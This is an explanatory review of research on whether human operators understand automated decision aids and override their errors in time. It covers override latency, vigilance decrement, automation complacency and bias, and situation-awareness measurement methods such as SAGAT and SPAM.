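# Measuring whether operators understand an automated decision aid and can override it in time

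## What it means to understand an automated aid and override it in time

An automated decision aid recommends or makes a decision that a person should be able to reject. Examples include a program that proposes a new course for an aircraft and software that flags a suspected bleed on a head scan. The operator is the person who works with the aid or supervises it and has the authority to override it. Employers and lawmakers count on operators to catch the aid's mistakes, but decades of experiments on complacency give reason to doubt that they will. To find out, researchers have to measure whether operators take in what the aid shows them and whether they override it soon enough to prevent harm.

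Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, put 131 undergraduates in this position. On each mission, the participant chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily outsiders could spot the vehicle. It also depended on how much each of these factors counted in that mission and on conditions along the route, such as rain. A decision aid called the Recommender calculated which vehicle to send and showed its choice as Plan A. In one version of the display, three bar graphs also showed the calculation, with a symbol for every condition included and the amount added or subtracted for it. The participant had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and not answering counted as a wrong answer.

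The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions, and the training warned participants that it would not always be right. Participants still failed to reject about 27% of the wrong advice.

### From the first sign to the override

If the aid leaves rain out of its calculation, the rain symbol appears on one vehicle's path on the map but is missing from the graph. This mismatch is the first sign of the error. The participant has to notice it, understand what it means (for instance, that the vehicle will arrive later than the graph shows), and decide whether the slip is big enough to change the answer. The experimenters put harmless slips into 10% of the missions with correct advice, so that participants couldn't safely pick Plan B whenever they spotted a slip. After deciding, the participant presses a button. In a laboratory the system responds immediately, whereas a car needs time to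 brake.

Override latency is the sum of these delays:

override latency = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond

The clock starts when the first sign becomes available, whether or not the operator is looking. If it started when the operator noticed the sign, someone who looked away for eight seconds and then reacted in one would be recorded as taking only one second.

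Other researchers divide the sequence differently. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah add up detection time, reaction time and machine response time, with detection time lasting until the decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Within monitoring, they separate detecting a cue from interpreting it. This distinction is useful in practice because a louder alarm may help an operator who has missed the cue, but not one who has seen it and doesn't know what it means.

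Many experiments stop timing before the override is complete. In a driving study, *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) defines decision time as the interval from the automated car's suggestion to the driver's key press, and notes that this can be shorter than take-over time, which also includes the first movements of the controls. A key-press time is therefore best read as a lower bound on override latency.

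### The time window

The window for overriding an aid runs from the first available sign of an error until the harm can no longer be prevented. An override latency of eight seconds may be excellent or useless, depending on how fast the harm approaches. An air traffic controller cannot lengthen the window by asking for a pause because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while the controller thinks.

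Nuclear engineers already use the term, and they calculate the window separately from human performance. Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009), in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, simulated accidents in a pressurised water reactor to find the latest moment at which operators could act, for example by starting the auxiliary feedwater system by hand, and still meet the criteria for preventing core damage. In the cases they examined, the operators had more time than they needed. A window that closes at the last useful action already allows for the plant's response, so comparing it with override latency risks counting that response twice.

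Under NUREG-1921 (2012), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on operator actions during a fire, analysts add the time for diagnosis to the time for execution, including the walk to the equipment. If the total exceeds the time available, they set the probability of failure to 1.0, however skilled the crew. They also treat the action as infeasible if the fire has knocked out every cue the crew would need for the diagnosis.

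In most settings the comparison is less clear-cut, because both quantities vary. Sherry and Bashatah illustrate how the same operator, following the same procedure, takes longer on some occasions than on others, while the time available changes too. An average latency below the average window can thus conceal many failures. They propose counting the share of runs in which the operator finishes too late, and they would accept less than 0.1%. The timely override rate turns this count around and applies it to the aid's errors:

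timely override rate = errors overridden before the window closes ÷ all errors the aid made

A low rate is not always the operator's fault. Sherry and Bashatah judged that no intervention could have worked in seven of the ten rear-end collisions for which they had data, because the car was travelling too fast or the hazard appeared too late. A longer window or a slower car might have helped in those seven, but better training would not have.

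### Explanation absorption

Explanation absorption measures what the operator understood, which none of these times do. It is the operator's score on questions that can be answered only from the explanation, taken at the moment the decision is due.

Both conditions in that definition matter. In the vehicle task, "Which vehicle uses less fuel?" would be a poor question because people can get the fuel figures from the map without reading the graphs. "How much did the aid add to the first vehicle's travel time for rain?" is better because only the graph shows the aid's figure. Some people will still guess correctly, so a fair test needs a comparison group that answers the same questions without having seen the explanation. The timing matters because a participant who works out the graph after 40 seconds has understood it but gets no credit in a task with a 25-second limit.

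Operators may also leave an on-screen explanation unread or unopened. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used newer versions of the vehicle task, with time limits of 24 and 30 seconds and an aid that was right 80% of the time. In one condition, participants could open the fuller explanation at any time. They opened it on 41% of missions, even though they didn't have to wait for it and it didn't clutter the display. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never opened it.

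"Explanation absorption" and "override latency" are working names, and searching the literature for them will turn up little. The closest established term for explanation absorption is comprehension. Another is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) reports that researchers have often studied it by measuring how much information a user has processed or understood at a given time. Situation awareness is broader than explanation absorption, however, since an operator can understand the traffic without knowing why the aid proposed a turn. Override latency corresponds to response time in most laboratory work and to take-over time in driving research, if timing starts and stops at the same points.

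### Four outcomes

An operator can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. Any decision about an aid's recommendation therefore falls into one of four cells.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Correct acceptance | Needless override |
| **Aid is wrong** | Missed override | Correct override |

The vocabulary varies between fields. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of experiments on how much an automated system should reveal about its workings, uses "correct rejection" for a correct override. Human-factors researchers call a missed override "misuse" and a needless one "disuse". Researchers who study AI advice usually call these "over-reliance" and "under-reliance".

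Measures that merge the cells can mislead. Someone who accepted everything the Recommender proposed in the 2024 experiment would have been right on 75% of missions without catching any errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that had tried to measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not distinguish accepting bad advice from rejecting good advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which rises when they accept more of its advice, whether good or bad. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar point about counting how often people switch to the AI's answer, which does not show whether they should have switched.

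Time pressure also affects the two mistakes differently. In a simulated baggage check, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that overall accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% when time was short. Misses of the target item rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by only 4.0. Misses and false alarms have very different consequences for a security service, but overall accuracy combines them.

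The same thing happened with explanations. When Tatasciore and colleagues showed participants the Recommender's fuller reasons in the 2024 experiment, participants correctly accepted its advice on about 91% of the missions where it was right, up from 86%. They correctly overrode it on 73% of the missions where it was wrong, up from 72%. The explanation improved people's use of the aid on average, almost entirely because they accepted good advice more often.

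Some of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis ask each participant for an answer before showing the AI's answer. Researchers can then distinguish people whom the advice persuaded from those who would have agreed anyway. This design is cleaner for studying influence but suits supervision less well, because an operator with ten seconds left seldom has time to work out an independent answer first.

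### A hundred errors

The four cells leave out time, and a correct override can still come too late. Suppose an aid is wrong in 100 trials, and an override must take effect within 10 seconds. Operators override 70 of the errors, but 14 of those overrides take effect too late. The timely override rate is therefore 56%.

Suppose the 56 timely overrides took 6 seconds on average and the 14 late ones took 12. The average latency of all 70 is then 7.2 seconds. A manufacturer could truthfully report that operators have 10 seconds to override the aid and take 7.2 on average, even though 44 of the 100 errors caused damage. The average leaves out the 30 errors that nobody overrode, because they have no latency. If the 14 slow operators had never reacted, the average would have improved to 6 seconds.

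One remedy is to keep all 100 errors in the count and plot the cumulative share overridden over time. In this example, the curve reaches 56% when the window closes at 10 seconds, which is the timely override rate, and levels off at 70%. More time or a faster control could therefore let operators override up to 14 more errors in time. A longer window would not help with the other 30, which operators either did not notice or did not recognise as errors.

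Real data have the same gap. Tatasciore and colleagues report mean decision times of about 11 seconds in the 2024 experiment, well within the 25-second limit, but they calculated them from correct decisions only. The means therefore exclude cases where participants accepted wrong advice. Most of the decisions they include are acceptances, so they don't strictly measure override latency. Accident records have the gap too. Of the 48 vehicle accidents that Sherry and Bashatah examined, 13 had no usable data, in some cases because the operator never intervened.

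The timely override rate also has a flaw: it doesn't count needless overrides, so an operator who rejects everything within a second scores 100%. If we add 900 trials in which the aid is right and operators reject 5% of that advice, they make 45 needless overrides beside the 70 correct ones, and nearly two overrides in five are mistakes. The share is this high because an aid that is usually right gives operators many more chances to reject good advice than bad.

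### Why a fast override is not enough

Operators can respond quickly by guessing. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people judged whether two faces matched. They were right about 60% of the time when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% of the time when they had 2 seconds or no limit. Guessing would score 50%, so the hurried judgements were only slightly better than chance. Operators can also follow a simple rule without understanding the aid's advice. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft while an aid displayed its confidence in its own advice. Many pilots reported that they disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, a rule that catches errors but also rejects good advice.

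A score called *d′* ("d-prime") can show whether people are only guessing. It comes from signal detection theory, a theory of judgements under uncertainty, and compares how often people accept right advice with how often they accept wrong advice. Anyone who accepts both equally often scores zero, whether by tossing a coin or by agreeing with everything. Participants in the 2024 vehicle experiment averaged about 2, so they could tell good advice from bad.

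The score does not show how participants caught the Recommender's errors. In practice missions without the aid, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, so many of them could have caught the errors by doing the calculations themselves, without looking at the Recommender's graphs. Because the experiment did not measure situation awareness, it is unclear from the data whether they did. The answer would matter outside the laboratory, where an operator who ignores the explanation is safe only while the task is simple enough to do unaided.

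Understanding an aid's error does not prevent harm if the operator cannot act in time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively: causal power (the ability to change what the system does), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when), self-control, and fitting intentions. The paper calls an option like a stop button that does not work a pseudo-option, and a working button that takes effect after the harm is done is little better. Later arguments about meaningful human control also rely on causal power and epistemic access. A test of oversight therefore has to record, for each of the aid's errors, what the operator had understood by the deadline and whether the override had taken effect by then.

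## Experiments on vigilance and complacency, 1948 to 2014

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from National Academies Press, reports that they missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and obvious reasons to concentrate. In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

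### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's test, published in 1948, was about as dull as the patrols. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, which they had to report. The pointer made 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

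Detection fell after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour watch. Shalev calls the fall drastic, but the National Academies Press chapter reports a drop of about 10%, followed by a more gradual decline. A 30-minute break restored performance completely. A telephone message an hour into the watch, encouraging participants to try harder, did the same for a while. Telling them in advance to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone" made no difference.

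Later experimenters found the same pattern with many other tasks and named it the vigilance decrement. At least half of the loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes. People also respond more slowly as a watch goes on, as they did in early experiments with watches of 40 to 50 minutes, described in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). A longer watch can therefore lower the timely override rate, because operators miss more errors and take longer over the ones they catch. A ten-minute trial of a new decision aid would show little of either effect.

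### Why people miss rare signals

Tired observers may report fewer signals because they see less well, or because they see just as well but want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory calls the required strength of evidence the response criterion and treats it separately from sensitivity, which *d′* measures.

A strict criterion can be perfectly rational. Suppose an operator has a *d′* of 2, roughly the level in the vehicle experiment, and wants to be right as often as possible. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the best criterion depends on how often the aid is wrong:

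| How often the aid is wrong | Errors the operator catches | Good advice the operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 case in 10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 case in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

The operator's eyesight and understanding are the same in all three rows. When only one case in a hundred contains an error, a case that looks slightly odd is almost certainly fine, so an operator who wants to be right as often as possible will report an error only when the evidence is very strong. That strategy treats a missed error as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion in the bottom row would be the same as in the top row, and the operator would again catch 84% of the errors.

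Many results fit this account. The National Academies Press chapter reports that *d′* often stays level during a watch while the criterion becomes stricter, perhaps because participants learn how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1960s experiment in which between 2% and 36% of the displays contained a target. Participants detected a larger share of the targets when targets were common, but also raised more false alarms. During the watch, hits and false alarms both tended to fall, and *d′* did not change.

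However, in 1963 J. Mackworth and Taylor found that *d′* fell during a watch even when a forced choice kept participants from withholding doubtful reports. A third possibility is that people stop attending for a while. Someone who looks away or daydreams produces neither hits nor false alarms. Klein and Feltmate point out that this is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that one study linked the decrement to all three causes, but that follow-up studies with the same method found robust effects only for the criterion and for lapses of attention.

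How to improve oversight depends on the cause. An employer can relax an operator's criterion by making clear that false alarms carry no penalty, but that won't help if the operator isn't watching.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Mackworth's participants only had to report a jump, but an operator in a chemical plant may also have to work out what has gone wrong and take over the controls. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people with this work while taking away what prepares them for it. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they regard operators as unreliable. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't automate, which may be an arbitrary collection.

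Manual skills are the first to fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner, yet usually has to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

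Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. People learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, close to what researchers now call situation awareness. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Because they haven't been controlling the process, they take longer to understand it, which adds more to override latency than a faster button can make up for.

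Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task. Engineers install the computer because it can make some decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

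*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's findings and from experience of industry, and reports no experiment of its own. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, which makes monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". This goes further than the evidence, because a drop of about 10% in detection is serious but doesn't make monitoring impossible. The paper's argument about skill and knowledge doesn't depend on the claim of impossibility.

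Bainbridge's remedies depend on how much time the operator has to respond. If a plant can safely run for several minutes while the operator thinks, the operator can shut it down manually. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they shouldn't build the plant.

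Bainbridge also wanted automation to fail obviously. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until operators have little or no time left to correct it. If operators are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace that people can follow, even where another method would be more efficient. But in a 1980 study by Ephrath, the whole system performed worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

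### Constant and variable reliability

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether people watch reliable automation less carefully. Participants did three jobs in a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving marker on target, ran pumps to keep the fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised an automatic system that looked after the engine gauges. The system normally detected and corrected faults. When it failed to, the participant had to notice the abnormal gauge and respond.

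For some participants, the automation consistently corrected either 87.5% of the faults (14 in every 16) or 56.25% (9 in every 16). For others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants whose automation had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths in the variable group.

In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore not too hard to see, and participants missed them only when they also had to handle the joystick and the pumps. This differs from Mackworth's clock test, in which participants missed signals even when they had nothing else to do. Parasuraman and colleagues called their result the first empirical evidence of how "complacency"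 caused by automation affects performance.

Operators in the experiment supervised the automation less well when it behaved consistently, although most buyers would want consistent automation. Designers would not make a real aid less dependable to keep its operators alert, and Bainbridge had already warned against artificially increasing computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. Seeding errors among real cases creates the same problem unless operators know about the practice and the errors can do no harm.

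### The first failure

Even the more reliable version of the automation in the 1993 study missed two of every 16 faults, so participants saw failures repeatedly, whereas the operator of a mature commercial system may go months without seeing one. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to that situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), where the automation failed only once in a session of about half an hour, either early or late. Participants doing several tasks were more likely to miss the failure than those who only monitored the same display, and they did worse when it came late in the session.

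This is a first-failure test, which measures how an operator responds to an aid's first error after a long run of correct performance. Each participant can take it only once, because after the first error they know that the aid can fail, have seen what a failure looks like, and will probably check more often. A second error would measure how well people supervise an aid that has recently failed. The two results can differ a great deal, and the effect of experience can last. The National Academies Press chapter cites several studies in which participants who trained with frequent signals later did better than those who trained with rare ones, regardless of the signal frequency in the later test.

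The test yields only one observation per person, so it needs many participants. If 24 people take it and 12 miss the error, the estimated miss rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 69%. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus ten percentage points would take nearly 100 participants. Experimenters comparing two displays need a separate group for each, because a person can experience a first failure only once.

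Proving that a system is safe takes far more people. When no participant misses the error, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true miss rate at about three divided by the number of participants, so sixty flawless responses are still compatible with a miss rate of 5%. Sherry and Bashatah would accept late interventions in less than 0.1% of cases. To demonstrate that for first failures, about 3,000 people would have to take the test and all respond in time.

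Most experimenters show each participant 20 errors to get more data. Their results are useful for aids that make frequent mistakes. For an aid that is almost always right, the results probably overstate how well operators perform, because participants are more alert after the first few errors.

### Omission and commission

In the 1993 simulation, the automation failed by doing nothing, but a decision aid can also give wrong instructions. Operators make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and an error of commission when they follow the aid's wrong advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999).

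Aviation Today (2000) reported an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The other half had only the instruments. The students with the aid learned beforehand that it could be wrong but that the instruments were always accurate, so they could have caught every mistake by checking the instruments.

Students with the aid responded correctly to about 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without the aid responded correctly to about 97% of the same events. When the instruments contradicted the aid's instructions, students followed the aid roughly two-thirds of the time.

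The omission result is convincing because students who had no aid noticed nearly all of the events, which makes it unlikely that the events were easy to miss or that the students weren't trying. The difference between the groups could fairly be called automation bias. The project report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* concludes that at least the omission errors came from having the aid and not from a general tendency towards complacency.

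According to the same report, however, students who had the aid did modestly better on all the events where it worked properly. Whether an aid like this improves performance overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose it raises the rate of correct responses by 2 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 38 points when it misses something. If all events are equally serious, the aid does more good than harm only if it misses fewer than 5% of them. The limit is lower if the events it misses are the dangerous ones.

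In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook events that the aid hadn't announced, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong instructions) but not errors of omission (missing unannounced events). One plausible reason is that wrong advice gives a trained operator something to check, while nothing prompts the operator to look for an event the aid hasn't announced.

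### How often should an operator check?

None of these experiments shows directly that participants were complacent, if complacency means checking less often than the automation's reliability warrants. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator can't look at several displays at once, so even one who divides attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking at the fuel tanks when a gauge goes wrong. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked and show that the operator checked less.

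A simple model shows what such a standard involves. Let each check cost *c* in time taken from other work, let the aid make *λ* errors an hour, and let an unnoticed error cost *k* for every hour it lasts. An operator who checks every *T* hours will, on average, find an error after *T*/2 hours. The total cost per hour is then:

cost = *c*/*T* + *λkT*/2

The first term falls as checks become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when:

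*T* = √(2*c*/*λk*)

If each check carries a loss of 1 unit, an unnoticed error carries a loss of 200 units an hour, and the aid makes one error an hour, the operator should check every six minutes. If the aid improves to one error every four hours, the best interval doubles to 12 minutes. Checking the better aid half as often is therefore optimal, although the operator will take twice as long on average to find each remaining error.

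When a failure is visible only briefly, even a sensible schedule for checking the gauge can produce a poor timely override rate. If a failure is visible for 10 seconds and the operator looks at the gauge every 30 seconds, the operator will see about a third of the failures. That is close to the detection rate in the constant-reliability group in 1993. A score that looks like negligence could therefore come from regular checking, although the similar rates are not evidence that those participants checked this way.

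Different models also give different standards. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation of this kind and concluded that it should be the same however reliable the automation was. The paper applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor it less efficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would be expected to make it less efficient. The objection thus has some empirical support, although how any group of participants is judged depends on the penalties a model assigns to checking and to missing a failure.

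Whether the operator was to blame may not matter much to a regulator, because a system in which well-organised operators catch a third of the failures is unsafe either way. It does matter when choosing a remedy. Training can't help people who already divide their attention as well as anyone could, so they need fewer tasks, a better alarm or more time.

### Recording what operators verify

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey answered the objection in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008) by directly measuring how participants checked the aid. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, the aid diagnosed it and recommended a repair. Participants could verify the diagnosis by opening readings on the screen, such as tank levels and flow rates, and the computer logged each one they opened.

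For each fault, the researchers knew which readings a person would need in order to confirm the diagnosis. They could therefore calculate:

verification score = necessary readings opened ÷ necessary readings

An operator who opens two of the four necessary readings gets a verification score of 50%. This score provides the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. Researchers can calculate it on every trial, including the many on which the aid is right, so they no longer have to wait for a rare failure to learn whether someone is checking. A first-failure test yields only one result per person.

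All participants had practised with the aid and knew that it could be wrong. Half had also seen it make some wrong diagnoses during practice. Later, after a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a wrong one. Both groups had been skipping some necessary checks, but those who had seen wrong diagnoses in practice skipped fewer. The minority who accepted the wrong diagnosis had generally checked less than the others.

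Experiencing failures thus changed behaviour more than a warning alone did, although it didn't eliminate incomplete checking. Training people with failures in a simulator also avoids the difficulty Bainbridge raised, since operators needn't lose trust in the real system because of deliberately added faults.

The score counts anything short of complete verification as a shortfall, so it still doesn't establish what operators ought to do. If the aid is right 99 times in 100 and a full check takes a minute, an operator with other urgent work might be wise to skip some readings, as the model that accounts for the burden of checking would imply. A score of 50% shows that the operator could not have confirmed the diagnosis, but to call the operator complacent we would also have to judge how much the missing checks were worth.

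Operators can also open a reading without taking it in. Bainbridge had noticed this with the logbooks that plants used to keep operators attentive, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In later experiments with the same kind of simulation, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some participants opened every reading that contradicted the aid and still followed its wrong diagnosis. Their verification counted as complete, but they had either not registered the contradiction or discounted it. A log of clicks or eye movements therefore gives an upper limit on explanation absorption, because operators can only have used information that appeared on the screen and may not have used all of it.

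### More automation, worse recovery?

By 2010 there were enough experiments for a synthesis. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both come from how people distribute their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and neither novices nor experts overcome it simply through practice. Automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. (Researchers have since studied the same errors among clinicians who use AI.)

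The review also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because training and practice helped but did not eliminate errors. In the study of crews by Skitka and colleagues, training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In the life-support simulation, practice with a faulty aid made participants check more.

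Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) asked whether people cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. Their meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments and ranked the automation by how far it went along a sequence of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. As the degree of automation rose, people generally performed better and had less work to do while everything functioned, but they performed worse when the automation failed, and their situation awareness was lower.

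The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from interpreting information to choosing what to do, as automated decision aids do. A controller whose system highlights two aircraft on converging courses still has to think of a solution, but one whose system proposes "turn left 20 degrees" can agree without working anything out. If the proposal is wrong, the controller has to start from the beginning with less time left.

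Eighteen experiments are few for such a general conclusion, particularly when their tasks and definitions of failure differ. Much of the research also used students with only a few hours' practice. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the idea with professional operators in realistic simulations of a nuclear power plant, and stated the result in the title of their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Trained crews with procedures, alarms and colleagues to consult may be better protected than a student alone at a screen. Performance in a control room may also have so many other influences that a modest effect of automation is hard to detect with the few crews available for such studies.

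## Testing what operators know while they work, from 1988 on

Most of the complacency experiments counted missed failures. The counts don't show whether an operator overlooked a sign, saw it without understanding it, or understood it without realising how soon it would matter. In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley published a definition of situation awareness that separates these cases, along with a way to test for each while people work.

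### Three levels of awareness

Endsley defined three levels of awareness: perceiving the relevant facts (level 1), understanding them (level 2), and anticipating what comes next (level 3). The US National Academies still used this definition in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022).

A pilot can have one level of situation awareness and lack another. Endsley's slides for a 2000 talk, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, describe how a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The crew wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their map labelled R, so they entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The pilots noticed more than a minute later that they were off course and spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They turned back towards Cali but kept descending. They knew their altitude,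 but nothing suggests that they knew how close the ground was.

Most of the delay came after the pilots had noticed the problem, so an alarm that sounded when they left the planned route would have saved little time.

Endsley also reported that poor situation awareness was a major cause in 88% of airline accidents involving human error between 1989 and 1992. Figures like this are hard to interpret because analysts who know how a flight ended can nearly always name something the crew should have known. Testing people during a task avoids this problem because the researcher decides beforehand what they need to know.

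### Stopping the simulation

Endsley's test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). It has six steps:

1. Researchers ask experts what someone doing the job needs to know, and write questions for all three levels.
2. During a simulated task, the computer freezes the simulation at a random moment.
3. The displays go blank, so the operator has to answer from memory.
4. The operator answers a selection of the questions.
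5. Researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation at the moment it froze, usually allowing a margin of error for numbers.
6. The displays come back and the task continues until the next freeze.

An air traffic controller might have to give the altitude of a particular aircraft (level 1), pick out an aircraft that isn't following its instructions (level 2), and say which two aircraft will come too close within three minutes if nobody acts (level 3). The simulation has to freeze at random times because a controller who expected a freeze would memorise the screen, and because freezing only when something had gone wrong would reveal that there was a problem.

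Each answer is either right or wrong, so researchers need a lot of them. If ten controllers each answer the same question at six freezes and get 70% of the answers right, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. It is probably larger, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. With a test of that size, researchers could easily miss a ten-point difference between two displays.

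The method can also measure how well operators have absorbed an aid's explanations, if the questions are about the aid. Sanneman and Shah (2022) propose using SAGAT for this in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*. Their framework sorts explanations by whether they tell the user what a system did, why it did it, or what it will do next. A researcher could freeze the simulation just before a decision is due and ask the operator about each. Sanneman and Shah caution that a good explanation supports awareness but doesn't guarantee it, and that awareness doesn't guarantee good performance.

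### Probes and self-ratings

Frank Durso and colleagues developed an alternative in the 1990s, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when there is a spare moment. The computer records two times:

- the time from the signal until the operator accepts the question, which indicates workload
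- the time from the question until the answer, which indicates awareness

A controller who already knows which of two aircraft is higher answers immediately. One who doesn't know but remembers where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search the screen. SPAM thus gives partial credit for knowing where to find a fact, whereas SAGAT gives none. Search time also matters for overrides, because an operator who has to search for a reading before rejecting the aid's advice has less time left to act.

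The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate themselves after the task. In its short version, they give scores from 1 to 7 for the demands on their attention, the attention they had to spare (the "supply"), and their understanding of the situation. The formula is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Someone who rates understanding at 6, demand at 5 and supply at 4 scores 5. SART is cheap and works outside a simulator, but people can't report what they failed to notice. A controller who never saw two aircraft converging may honestly rate understanding at 6. The formula also mixes awareness with workload. If demand had been 2 instead of 5, the same person would have scored 8 without understanding the traffic any better.

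### Does asking change the answer?

Critics of SAGAT object that it tests memory. Operators with a good display may choose not to memorise altitudes they can read at a glance, and so score badly even though they can work safely. Stopping the task could also change how people behave when it resumes, for instance by leading them to study whatever the last questions were about.

SPAM avoids blank screens, but operators accept questions when they are least busy, so the method may miss the moments when awareness is worst. Answering also adds to their work, and a question can draw their attention to something they had missed. An operator who has overlooked a falling tank level will probably look at the tank when asked about it. If the aid has just made an error involving that tank, the researcher can no longer tell whether the operator would have caught the error unprompted.

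Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM across the published research. SAGAT detected differences between test conditions in more than nine in ten studies, and SPAM in about two-thirds. The two methods predicted performance equally well. Endsley found little support for concerns about memory and interruption in SAGAT, and more evidence that SPAM intruded on the task.

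Endsley was assessing her own method, and the share of studies that detect a difference is a crude measure of sensitivity. It depends on how many people took part and how much the conditions differed, and it rises if researchers leave null results unpublished. But others have also judged SAGAT favourably. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) covered 14 earlier reviews and 38 measurement tools, and found little evidence of validity for most of the tools. SAGAT had the most evidence, although it was awkward to use, and the paper suggests treating it as current best practice.

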